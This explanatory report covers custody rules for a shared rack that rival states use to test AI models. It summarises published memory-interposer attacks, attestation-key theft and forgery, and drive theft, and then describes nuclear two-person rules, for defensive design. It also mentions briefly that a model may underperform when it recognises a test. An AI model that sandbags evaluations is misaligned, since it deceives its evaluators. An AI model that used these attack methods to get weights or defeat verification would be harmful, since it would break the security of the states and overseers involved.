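# Two-person rules and dual control for AI evaluation hardware shared by rival states

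## The shared rack, the two states and what each must protect

A two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone can reach a protected object, each able to detect a wrong act by the other. Armed forces use it for nuclear weapons, and the US Air Force calls it the two-person concept. The rule exists because vetting cannot make it completely safe to rely on one person, since a trusted insider can turn disloyal, come under threat or make a mistake.

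Researchers who study international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to describe computers that would need similar custody. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that governments may want to test each other's AI models, for instance to check that capabilities are advancing slowly. It identifies three difficulties: making sure the right model is tested, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the tests effective. Custody rules can help with the first two, but they cannot make a poor test effective. How much they can help depends on what is in the room and what each state stands to lose there.

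### One rack, two states

In this hypothetical case, two rival states jointly guard a site with a single rack of AI servers, a locked cabinet about the height of a person. The owner state has built an AI model. The testing state has written questions for it and wants to learn from the answers whether the model is dangerous. The host, which runs the building, may be either state or a third party. A single rack is a realistic size for this purpose. Nvidia sells a rack-sized machine with 72 AI chips, and Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, treat units of roughly that kind as sensible to enclose and inspect. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, expects that a site where rivals examine each other's computations could be as small as three racks. Very strict guarding is practical at that scale but not for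 a whole data centre.

In outline, a round of testing would begin with engineers from both states inspecting the servers and watching the installation. The owner state then submits its model and the testing state submits its questions, both encrypted. The rack runs the questions through the model, releases only the kind of result both states agreed on beforehand, perhaps one score for each category of question, and then erases everything. AI chips often develop faults, and somebody has to open the cabinet to replace them. Harack and colleagues point out that each repair puts the verification at risk unless an inspector from the other state oversees it.

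A host state also has powers that no contract removes. Even if somebody else formally controls the room, the host can seize the site by force, restrict which people and equipment get in, and monitor the signals that come out. Harack and colleagues therefore lean towards putting the site in a neutral country.

### Secret weights, secret questions, honest results

The owner state most needs to protect its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model behaves as its makers want. The largest models have a trillion or more. Anyone who has the weights needs only a modest amount of code to run the model. A rival that copied them could run the model on its own chips, train away its safeguards and search it for weaknesses, all without paying for its development. Only the owner state bears this loss, which is permanent because nobody can undo the copying.

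The testing state must keep its questions secret, above all from the owner state. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has already seen its test questions to a student who has peeked at an exam. Models see test questions even when no one intends to cheat. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models, and other work in which scores rose with the amount of leakage and the size of the model. A rival government that obtained the questions could train its model on them deliberately. If the testing state found out, it would have to write new ones. Questions about weapons would also reveal some of what the testing state's experts know.

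Both states need genuine results, meaning results that the agreed model produced on the agreed questions. The testing state ends up trusting a dangerous system if someone turns a fail into a pass, for example by loading a tamer model, while the owner state faces an undeserved accusation if someone turns a pass into a fail. The testing state is probably more exposed, since the test may be its only view of the model. A genuine result can still mislead if the model underperforms when it recognises a test. Evaluation designers have to address that problem, because no guard at the rack can solve it.

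These losses call for different kinds of protection. Cankaya borrows a condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell for an adversary that wants to stay hidden. Such an adversary holds back when

*p* × *C* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of exposure and *G* the expected gain from cheating. A forged result fits this condition fairly well: once the testing state discovers the forgery, it can discard the result and demand another run, so most of the gain disappears. Stolen weights fit it badly. *G* may be enormous, and the thief keeps it after detection. A watcher who notices the theft an hour later has therefore protected the results much better than the weights.

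### How a processor can keep secrets from its operator

Until recently, as Isaac and colleagues describe it, either the evaluators had to hand over their questions or the developer had to hand over its weights. A trusted execution environment (TEE) offers an alternative. It is a processor feature that isolates a running program, and usually encrypts it, so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell chips with this feature.

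Trask and colleagues explain that the protection begins in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and can use it to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Memory encryption uses a separate, temporary key, which the chip creates when the protected program starts and destroys when it stops. The chip uses this key to scramble whatever the program holds in the server's main memory, so a technician who simply pulled out a memory module and read it would find gibberish.

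Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about what it is and which software it has loaded. As the machine starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any character of the file changes. The chip signs the list of hashes. Each state sends the machine a fresh random number, which the signed statement must include, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one. Each state then compares the hashes with the values it expects, which it can compute itself by building the same software from published source code. It sends its secrets only if everything matches, over an encrypted channel whose key also appears in the signed statement.

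Neither state has to trust the other's claims about the software on the rack. Both approve all code before it runs. If part of the code is secret, its owner can redact it, and the software then checks that the hidden lines call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. Whoever starts the protected machine can also switch it off, but has no other special privileges.

Attestation of the software does not show that the weights in the rack are the ones the owner state actually uses. Harack and colleagues propose closing this gap with cryptographic commitments, short strings that each fit only one set of data and do not reveal it. If the owner state's machines produce commitments to the weights while the model is in ordinary use, the testing state can later confirm that the same weights are in the rack.

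### Why it still matters who can touch the machine

Trask and colleagues say explicitly that a TEE still requires trust. Its guarantee holds as long as the machine's operator and the chip's maker do not collude against the user. A company that rents servers from a cloud provider can usually accept that risk. Rival states will find it harder, since one of them may be the operator, and the manufacturer is subject to some government's laws. Cankaya thinks rivals are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own. A suspicious state cannot settle the matter by examining the chip, either. Harack and colleagues note that techniques that might reveal the full structure of an advanced chip would destroy it.

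Sources disagree about what someone with physical access to the rack could learn or change. Trask and colleagues hold that an operator who physically inspected the memory could not recover the data in readable form. Harack and colleagues warn that a state with access to the hardware might extract sensitive data or add code that changes how the system behaves. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

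The more cautious view seems right because the signed statement used in attestation lists only software. It would not list an interposer, a small device placed between a memory module and its slot to observe or redirect memory traffic. And if anyone extracts the secret numbers from a genuine chip, a different machine can sign statements that pass every remote check.

A state that checks the rack from its own capital thus assumes that nobody has interfered with the machine in the room. The cryptography cannot establish this, so people have to, and the rules for nuclear custody are an obvious source of methods. A no-lone zone is a marked area in which nobody may be alone. Dual control means that an act requires two people who hold different keys, codes or permissions. An opposing pair is two escorts, one from each state, who watch each other and the hardware. In the running example, the floor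 around the rack would be a no-lone zone, the cabinet would open only under dual control, and a technician replacing a failed chip would work in front of an opposing pair. The opposing pair is the main departure from nuclear practice, where both people normally serve the same government and want the same outcome.

### What exists and what is still a proposal

Organisations have tried confidential testing with each other on a small scale. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot that staff of the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the AI company Anthropic ran with OpenMined. OpenMined is a non-profit that writes software for computing on data its users cannot see. The partners used stand-ins for anything secret. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced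 the institute's questions. The test ran in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.

Preparing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, executing the code and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The pilot examined how two organisations agree on a computation. It was not intended to test the attestation, let alone to withstand a hostile host, and OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that no real secrets were at stake.

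In 2026, AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished questions from the industry consortium MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own questions. A government body has therefore already used secret questions to test a foreign company's model whose weights are also secret.

However, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation report, so in the running case it would be the owner state, the host and part of the inspectorate. Trask and colleagues also report that some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted, and that outsiders could not independently reproduce the exact builds of the operating system. A rival state would have good reason to refuse such terms, even though partners who trust each other can accept them.

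US officials are interested too. According to NIST's *Announcement*, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations in which models, data or test questions must stay confidential, for reasons that may include national security.

For states that do not trust each other, only designs exist, and these rely on guards and inspection. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides inspect and then monitor, where in normal operation nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the building without the other's consent. Harack and colleagues believe construction could start immediately, but say some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues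 (2025) call for small "trusted clusters" that both sides can physically secure, which they list among the things that still need to be built.

Cankaya rejects the idea of a chip that both rivals trust, and instead has the owner state, the testing state and a third party each install their own machines. All the machines receive the same inputs, and nothing leaves the site unless their outputs agree. This would replace the single rack with three small clusters, but they would still need guards. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of who enters and which devices they handle, and regards physical monitoring against tampering as necessary for the foreseeable future. The design also comes close to the opposing pair, because the owner of the hardware may insist that inspectors come from diverse backgrounds and watch each other. So the case for watching the rack does not depend on confidence in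 TEEs.

Two-person custody of a rival's model remains a proposal. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in May 2026, the US Treasury Secretary spoke of a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. On 26 September a short bulletin, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), announced that the two countries had agreed to establish the dialogue, with a round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The bulletin mentions neither joint testing nor shared custody of hardware. It is also unclear who would send the testers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an American evaluation process that is voluntary and contested, and a Chinese system with no clearly empowered body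 to assess the risks of the most advanced models.

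## What a person at the rack can do, and which attacks a watcher stops

Guards can protect the rack only from attacks that somebody carries out in the room. The people who write their rules therefore need to know how long such an attack takes, whether the attacker has to open or restart the server, and what an inspector could find afterwards. Research from 2025 gives fairly good figures for interposers, but the evidence on other kinds of tampering is thinner, and some of it comes from ordinary personal computers.

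### Interposers on the memory

A server keeps most of its working data in memory modules that plug into slots on the main circuit board. Everything the processor writes to a module or reads back passes through the slot, so an attacker would want a device there. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed in 2020 that someone who watched this traffic could learn a protected program's secrets from the pattern of addresses it used. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, cites an earlier estimate that such equipment would cost about $170,000.

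In autumn 2025, two university teams published three attacks that cost far less. The attacks targeted Intel's server TEEs, SGX and TDX, and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP.

WireTap, an attack developed at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Purdue University, extracts cryptographic keys from SGX by reading the traffic of DDR4, an older generation of server memory (Underhill, *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, 2025). The parts cost under $1,000 second-hand. *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that extracting the attestation key takes about 45 minutes, but this figure deserves some caution because it comes from a digest of press coverage.

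Battering RAM, an attack developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, is cheaper still. KU Leuven puts the cost of the small circuit board it uses at less than 50 euros. The board redirects memory traffic, rather than only listening to it, so that the attacker can reach memory that should be off limits. It works against both Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* accepts that an attacker with high system privileges and access to the motherboard could alter protected data as well as read it. After an earlier attack by the same researchers, the manufacturers added software fixes, including a startup check for misdirected memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that Battering RAM gets past that check.

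In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Purdue extended the listening attack to DDR5, the newer memory in current servers. They built their equipment for under $1,000 and say a computer hobbyist could do the same. They demonstrated the attack on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds the fourth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 to the affected models. On the AMD machine, the researchers extracted signing keys from a protected program despite a feature AMD had introduced to hide encrypted memory from the server's operator.

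TEE.fail requires control of the server's operating system as well as physical access. The equipment can capture only a small part of the memory at a time, so Chuang and colleagues also altered the kernel, the core of the operating system, to make the secrets appear in that part. A TEE is supposed to protect a program even from a hostile kernel, so attestation does not have to cover the kernel, and the altered Intel machine still had fully trusted status. This requirement is a serious obstacle for a visiting technician, who needs an accomplice with administrator's rights or a way to gain them at the rack. A host that administers the server already has those rights. The two states can reduce the host's advantage by approving the server's operating system along with the test software and letting no single person change it.

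Press reports often say that TEE.fail takes three minutes. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) uses the words "three-minute attack" after describing the device in the memory slot and the compromised kernel. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the same passage, so the two count as one report. Neither explains when the three minutes start or end. Chuang and colleagues' own summary of their work gives no time, but it says that the key leaks from a single signing operation, which makes a short capture plausible. Three minutes may well be how long the attack takes on a machine that somebody has already prepared. Nothing supports reading it as the length of the whole visit, from opening the cabinet to closing it. It is also not a safe minimum, because a state could build better equipment than a university laboratory did on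 a hobbyist's budget.

To fit an interposer, an attacker has to open the server and, on ordinary machines, switch it off first. Removing the device requires a second shutdown. Both states would notice a shutdown during a test, because the protected program would stop and the temporary key to its memory would disappear. But a shutdown for repairs before a test would look normal, so an attacker could fit the device while the rack holds no secrets and wait for the weights to arrive. Escorts therefore have to watch the rack from the day the hardware is delivered, as closely before the weights are loaded as afterward.

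An inspection after an attack may come too late. KU Leuven says that someone with access to the motherboard, such as a maintenance worker, could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. Goodin reports that the TEE.fail device, one version of which fits in a 17-inch briefcase, does not need to be reconnected after the attack. A person who opens the server while an interposer is in place can see it if they know what belongs there.

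All three attacks used memory modules in slots. Some rack-sized AI machines have memory soldered to the board, which would make an interposer much slower to fit. That would help the escorts, but it would not rule out an attack by a state with a good electronics laboratory.

### Why the encryption gives way

Memory encryption ought to make intercepted traffic useless. It fails here because it is deterministic: the same input always produces the same output. If *k* is the key, *a* the address in memory and *m* the content, then the encrypted text *c* is

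*c* = *E*(*k*, *a*, *m*)

and nothing else enters into it. When a program writes the same content to the same address twice, an interposer sees the same encrypted text twice. Suppose a program keeps storing either "yes" or "no" at one address. An observer sees only two different strings of gibberish, but can tell every time which of them appears. One known case is then enough to decode all the others. Intel describes the result as a dictionary that translates encrypted text into plain text, and says it works on data with little variety. Cryptographic keys can fall into this category because software often processes them in small pieces, each with only a few possible values.

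Battering RAM exploits the same weakness differently. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), it makes several addresses lead to one physical location in memory. Because the encryption includes nothing that changes from one write to the next, the processor cannot reliably detect old content that somebody has put back.

Intel once sold a stronger design in its version of SGX for personal computers. It mixed in a value that changed with every write, so identical contents produced different encrypted texts. But it protected only a few hundred megabytes, and a server may need to protect a terabyte. Goodin reports that the stronger method seriously slows performance at that size. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that no update can replace the encryption in existing processors.

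The researchers suggest that, in the meantime, programmers place a changing counter beside each piece of sensitive data before the processor encrypts it, so that the contents never repeat. In the version Goodin describes, every 64 bits of data need a 64-bit counter, which doubles the memory required. That might be acceptable for keys, but it would be expensive for a model with a trillion weights.

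New hardware had not clearly solved the problem by late 2026. AMD's latest server processors, called Venice, were shipping by July, according to xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 "Venice" to 256 Cores* (2026), but it is unclear whether their memory encryption differs from the previous generation's. Sakurai wrote in September that it was unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Recent Intel processors offer an optional integrity mode that adds protection against Battering RAM's redirection. This mode would not stop a device that only reads, and Intel lists the processors that offer it among those affected by TEE.fail.

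### How a stolen key does harm elsewhere

The attestation key, a few dozen bytes long, may be the most useful thing to take from the memory. Sakurai notes that on Intel's TEEs this key passes through main memory, where an interposer can capture it. Whoever holds the key can sign statements for a machine that has no protection. Chuang and colleagues say the forged statements can come from any processor, and Goodin says that includes processors from other manufacturers.

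Suppose the testing state is also the host, and its engineers extract the key during a repair two weeks before a test. On the day of the test, escorts from both states stand around the rack and nobody touches it. The owner state asks for attestation over the network. The host's staff send the request to a different server in another building, which replies with a statement that passes the usual checks. The owner state then sends its weights to a machine whose operator can read them, while the escorts truthfully report that they saw no tampering. If the owner state were the host, it could use the same trick to collect the test questions and invent the scores.

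Parts of this have already worked in experiments. Chuang and colleagues ran unprotected AI software that still passed the attestation check for Nvidia's AI chips by using a statement from a chip in a different computer. Goodin explains that this is possible because the statement does not identify the protected machine that the chip serves. The researchers also attacked a copy of Secret Network, a blockchain service that promises private transactions. They read a key from one participant's machine and used it to obtain the master key that protects the whole network.

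The stolen key need not come from the guarded rack. A state could buy a server of the same model and take as long as it liked to extract the key in its own laboratory. The two states can defend against this by recording each processor's identity at installation and rejecting statements from any other processor. Sakurai proposes certificates that would show which organisation holds a machine. These would expose a key taken from a machine elsewhere, but the scheme relies on the attacker being unable to reach the certified machine. A key taken from the shared rack would carry the rack's own identity and be accepted. Once identities are recorded, safety therefore depends on guarding a known set of processors from the moment they are registered, which a two-person rule is suited to do. If the guarding fails even once, the stolen key remains useful until someone revokes it, and nobody will think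 to revoke it if the theft left no trace.

### Outside the manufacturers' promises

Intel and AMD do not regard these results as failures of their products. Intel says TEE.fail does not change its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures, and AMD responded similarly to Battering RAM. AMD told Goodin that SEV-SNP can help against someone who removes the memory and reads it later, but does not cover interception while the machine is running. Nvidia replied that physical controls reduce the risk to its chips.

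Customers could easily have missed the exclusion. Goodin found that Nvidia had promised protection even against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that more than a dozen other organisations had given confusing, misleading or false assurances. The exclusion makes commercial sense. Intel says full protection would make servers significantly more expensive to own, and most customers rent machines from a cloud company that guards its buildings and has little reason to attack its customers.

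Rival states cannot rely on that. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a proposal for checking secret software, concludes from TEE.fail that a party with an incentive to cheat should not have physical access to the machine, and recommends a neutral host such as a cloud provider. The advice is sound, but Goodin points out that a government might be able to order a cloud company to attack its own machines. A company that is neutral in a commercial dispute may not be neutral between the government whose laws it obeys and that government's rival.

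### Added parts, service ports and drives

AI chips are harder to attack than the memory beside them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examines the protection in Nvidia's H100. The H100's designers expected an attacker who could alter the chip's firmware, remove or reinsert the chip, and watch the connection between the chip and the main processor. Traffic on that connection is encrypted, so tapping it should not reveal the weights. The weights are readable in the memory inside the chip's package, but an attacker would have to cut the package open to reach them, with a high chance of ruining the chip. This would require a laboratory, and nobody could do it unnoticed at a guarded rack.

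All of this depends, however, on the main processor, where a protected program prepares data for the AI chip and controls the chip's settings. Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising that program also undermines the AI chip's protection, so an interposer on the ordinary memory can expose a model that runs almost entirely on AI chips.

A person at the rack can also attack other parts of the circuit board. *Hello Again* (November 2026) describes a small added board that connects to a laptop's firmware chip and defeats a safeguard against restoring old data. *Not Discrete Enough* (2026) describes an attack on a separate security chip that many computers use to record which software they started with. The attack needs only cables worth at most $5, while equipment to listen to the chip costs between about $10 and $1,499. An older attack on three generations of AMD processors manipulated voltage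 to load altered firmware and decrypt protected data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Another AMD Zen 'Secure Encrypted Virtualization' Vulnerability Demonstrated by Researchers*.

These attacks require someone to open the machine, and those that interfere with start-up generally involve a restart. None of these sources gives a time that would apply to an AI rack. The visit might be short, because much of the work is finding the right points on the circuit board, which a state could do at home on an identical one. An added board stays visible to anyone who looks inside, while temporary cables may leave no trace. The attacker gains influence over how the machine starts and over the records of the start-up. That could include control of the operating system, which TEE.fail requires.

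An attacker can gain similar control through a service port without opening the server. Most servers contain a service controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to restart the machine or update its firmware. Plugging in a cable takes seconds and costs almost nothing, though the work that follows may take longer. A restart or firmware change may show up in the logs, unless the attacker also controls the logs. Gu and colleagues include misuse of the service controller among the attacks that the H100's protection should withstand, so this attack should not reveal the weights directly.

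A malicious expansion card is more intrusive because it can read and write memory without going through the processor. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a system for detecting cheats in computer games, does not protect against such cards because they bypass the operating system's controls. A TEE offers more protection, as it denies outside devices direct access to a protected program's memory, but the rest of the server, including its operating system, may still be exposed.

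Drives are easier to remove. On many servers they slide out at the front without tools or a shutdown, and the thief leaves either an empty bay or a substitute with the wrong serial number. If the designers follow the usual practice that Gu and colleagues describe, the protected program encrypts data before it reaches the drive, so the thief can't read it without the key. But a trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a single drive. If the thief's state later obtains the key from the server's memory, it can decrypt a complete copy of the model. The two states should therefore treat even an encrypted drive as secret and destroy it on site when it fails.

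Someone could fit an interposer, a card or a small radio in one visit, and it might then stay in the cabinet for months with no extra effort. They would still have to get the data out over the air, through a cable or by coming back for the device. This could be difficult for a model, because of the volume of data, but would be easy for a key. Escorts who see only a closed cabinet cannot find such a device, so somebody from each side has to look inside and compare the contents with an agreed record.

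### What an observer can catch

A competent observer at the rack knows what belongs in the server, stands close enough to see the technician's hands and has the authority to stop the work. An ordinary guard might watch someone fit an interposer and take it for a routine memory replacement. The briefcase of equipment for TEE.fail would be hard to explain even to a guard, but the Battering RAM board is small enough to pass for a spare part. Even a competent observer may miss a device connected briefly at the back of the cabinet, and a few minutes of distraction would make all of these attacks easier.

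Some attacks need nobody at the rack, so an escort there cannot stop them. Someone may have altered a part before delivery, or the manufacturer may have built in a weakness. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that a spy agency and a manufacturer could together produce valid attestations for a fake machine. Electronics also give off electromagnetic signals, which researchers have used to study AI chips, although Gu and colleagues say that attacks on these chips typically assume the attacker already shares the chip with the victim. Whoever controls the building's power or cooling can interrupt a test, and TEEs do not guarantee that a machine stays available. Software flaws are the best documented of these dangers. Tom's Hardware reports that an attack called Fabricked gave a malicious host full access to AMD-protected memory and let it forge attestations, all without physical access. *Insecure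 Despite Proven Updated* describes another software attack, which extracts the secret an older AMD processor uses to derive its attestation keys. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) acknowledges research in which a malicious host infers sensitive data from protected machines, and says that careful programming can prevent it. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights by analysing encrypted data. To guard against all of these attacks, the two states need to inspect hardware before installation, shield it, and promptly install software updates that both approve.

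| Attack | Access and interruption | Reported cost and time | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A competent observer would stop** | | | |
| WireTap or TEE.fail equipment on the memory | Open server, shutdown; TEE.fail also needs control of the operating system | Under $1,000; about 45 minutes for WireTap, three minutes of unclear scope for TEE.fail | Visible while fitted; perhaps none later |
| Battering RAM board fitted in plain view | Open server, shutdown, high system privileges | Under 50 euros; no time reported | Visible while fitted; none later |
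| Cutting open an AI chip | Chip removed to a laboratory | No figures reported | Probably a ruined chip |
| Removing a drive | Front of the cabinet, often no shutdown | No figures reported | Empty bay or wrong serial number |
| **An observer might miss** | | | |
| Brief connection to a service port | Back of the cabinet, server stays closed | No figures reported | Possibly a log entry |
| Small part added during a genuine repair | Open server, usually a restart | $5 or less to $1,499 for attacks on a separate security chip | Visible if it stays; perhaps none if removed |
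| Device left from an earlier visit | One visit to fit it, perhaps another to collect it | Same as the device itself | Visible only to someone who looks inside |
| **Nobody needs to be at the rack** | | | |
| Parts altered before delivery | Factory, warehouse or transport | No figures reported | Possibly none that inspection can find |
| Electromagnetic emanations | A receiver within range | No figures reported | None at the rack |
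| Manipulated power or cooling | The building's supply systems | No figures reported | Interrupted or failed tests |
| Software flaws | Control of the server's software, from anywhere | No equipment at the rack | Possibly none |

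## What the nuclear two-person rule requires

The U.S. Air Force has published its two-person rule in enough detail for others to borrow from it. Until 2020 the rule had its own short instruction, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013). *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) replaced that instruction and four others, and its current wording dates from an April 2022 amendment. "Surety" means safety, security and control together.

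The aim of the 2013 instruction was to make sure that a lone person could not perform a wrong act on a weapon, while the aim of the current one is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such acts. The newer aim is more modest and probably more realistic, since a second person may notice a wrong act too late to prevent it. At the AI rack, noticing too late matters most for the weights, since nobody can undo their theft.

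### Where the rule applies

The rule protects nuclear weapons, the systems that carry and launch them, and critical components. A component is critical if bypassing, activating or tampering with it could help to arm, launch or misdirect a weapon. Any area that contains one of these is a no-lone zone. Units mark the zone clearly at its internal entry points, but they may not put up signs outside that would show where the rule applies.

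Two-person control can protect a critical component from production until destruction, or for only part of that time. If control lapses, technicians must verify the component again before anyone relies on it.

People working in the zone must follow the rule until authorised colleagues relieve them or they have secured the weapon. If they see a wrong act, they must immediately try to stop it, and they must report any departure from the rule to their supervisor. The second person therefore needs the authority to interrupt the first, whatever their ranks.

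### Who counts as a second person

A team consists of at least two people. The commander authorises them, and their supervisor verifies that each one meets five conditions:

- They hold a certificate from the personnel reliability programme, the Air Force's system for vetting people who work with nuclear weapons.
- They know the surety requirements of the task.
- They can promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure.
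- They have completed surety training.
- They have orders to perform this particular task.

A team member, unlike a bystander, must be able to detect a wrong act. The current instruction's glossary ties this ability to the task being performed, so someone who qualifies for one job may not qualify for another. The team member must also be able to detect the act "promptly", so someone who would discover it the next morning, while reading the maintenance log, doesn't qualify.

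An instructor trains people in person before they start nuclear work and again every 15 months. The training ends with a closed-book test of at least 20 questions, drawn at random from an approved collection. The pass mark is 80 per cent, and anyone who fails must take remedial training and then a different test. The test is a reasonable check on whether people know the rules, but it cannot show whether they would notice a colleague connecting the wrong cable. The Air Force depends on the supervisor's judgement for that.

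The rule also excludes some people because they know too much. People with access to Sigma 14, an Energy Department category for information about how someone might deliberately set off a weapon without authority, may not join a team that could reach one. The Air Force presumably does not want the people who best understand a weapon's weak points to have access to it. This separation would be difficult for an AI rack, because an escort who can recognise an interposer probably has a fair idea of how to fit one. If the two states excluded such people, they would lose their most competent observers.

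### An opportunity is enough

Everyone must report a violation if they detect that a lone person in a no-lone zone has had the opportunity to tamper with or damage a protected item. The U.S. Air Force defines opportunity as the time and physical proximity needed to do so. A violation requires neither intent nor evidence of damage. If a technician spends ten minutes alone beside an open missile component, that is a violation even if they touch nothing.

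Under this definition, investigators do not have to find traces of tampering, which a skilled attacker might not leave. A witness can also report that a colleague was alone for too long without accusing them of tampering. But the definition's value depends on how accurately the rule-writers estimate the time needed for the quickest harmful act.

The rule allows some lapses for the same reason. A momentary breach is not a violation if nobody had the opportunity to do anything wrong. Team members may lose sight of each other during certain tasks, and one of them may go briefly out of sight to do a specific job if constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible. When more than two people are present, one may be out of sight for longer if they cannot affect the weapon from where they are. The Air Force's example is a lavatory inside the zone. The rest of the team must know where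 the person is and why.

People may also depart from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens someone's safety or the security of a weapon. War exercises do not count as emergencies. Unlike the 2013 instruction, the current one requires these emergencies to be reported to the base's weapons safety office. The safety rules for a particular weapon system can authorise further exceptions.

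### Visitors, gatekeepers and newcomers

Someone who does not qualify for a two-person team can enter the zone to perform a specific, necessary task if a complete team escorts them, which means at least three people in all. In 2013 the Air Force wrote that escorts "should" be capable of detecting wrong acts, but it now writes that they "must" be.

Supervisors have to brief everyone before they enter the zone. They tell workers about the planned operation, the zone's boundaries, the location of the weapons or components, and emergency procedures. They tell visitors at least which precautions apply, who will escort them and what to do in an emergency. The briefing also helps the escorts, who can more easily recognise a departure from a plan that everybody has heard.

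The people who control the entrance must also follow the two-person rule, and they may not form a team with someone inside. Neither instruction gives a reason, but the danger is fairly clear. If a guard at the door counted as the second person, a technician could work alone at the weapon while the records showed two people on duty. The guard would also have to choose between watching the technician and watching the door.

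Newcomers sometimes start work with an interim certificate. Two people with interim certificates may not form a team, so every pair includes at least one fully certified person. Similarly, the Air Force does not let pilots with interim certificates fly single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, because no second person would be present.

### When the whole team might be disloyal

A two-person team offers no protection if both members agree to do something wrong. The Air Force has two further measures that limit what even a complete team can reach or know.

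Split handling applies when designers have divided a launch function between two or more critical components. The Air Force then prevents any one person or team from having access to all of them. Two disloyal technicians could perhaps tamper with one component, but they would need another team's help to control the entire function.

Split knowledge applies the same principle to information, separating the information in a critical component so that no individual or team can learn all of it. Similarly, during some maintenance at missile launch centres, the door has two combination locks. In one permitted arrangement, the person monitoring the door knows one combination and the maintenance team knows the other, so the team cannot open the door on its own.

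Split handling could be useful at the rack. A thief who takes an encrypted drive also needs the key from the server's memory, so the two states could have one crew replace drives and a different crew open the servers. A corrupt pair of escorts could then steal the encrypted weights or attack the memory, but not both. This would do much less against a state, because if each crew contains an opposing pair, each state has someone in both crews and can combine what they obtain.

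### How the Air Force decides whom to trust

The first of the five conditions is reliability, because a competent observer who wants the attack to succeed is useless or worse. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016) requires candidates to be US citizens with a security clearance, which investigators review every five years. Medical staff evaluate the candidate's health history. A certifying official, who in an operational unit is normally the commander, reviews the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person. The official looks for qualities such as technical skill, emotional stability, sound judgement and a positive attitude to nuclear work. If the official loses confidence in someone's reliability, that alone is enough to disqualify them.

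Screening continues for as long as the person holds the job. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), certifying officials must observe people's behaviour frequently and consistently. Members agree to let officials and doctors look into their lives on and off duty, including medical, police and credit records. Military members take a drug test every year. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) adds that people in certain nuclear command-and-control posts can also be given random polygraph tests. Anyone who spends more than 60 days on deployment or leave, where nobody can evaluate them, has another records check and interview before returning to nuclear duties.

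Members also have to report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's, and staying silent may cast doubt on their own fitness. The certifying official can suspend a person for three months and extend the suspension up to a year. By then the person must either return to duty or lose their certification. The Department of Defense says that losing it is not a punishment. That probably makes reporting easier, because someone who reports a drinking problem is not asking for anyone to be prosecuted.

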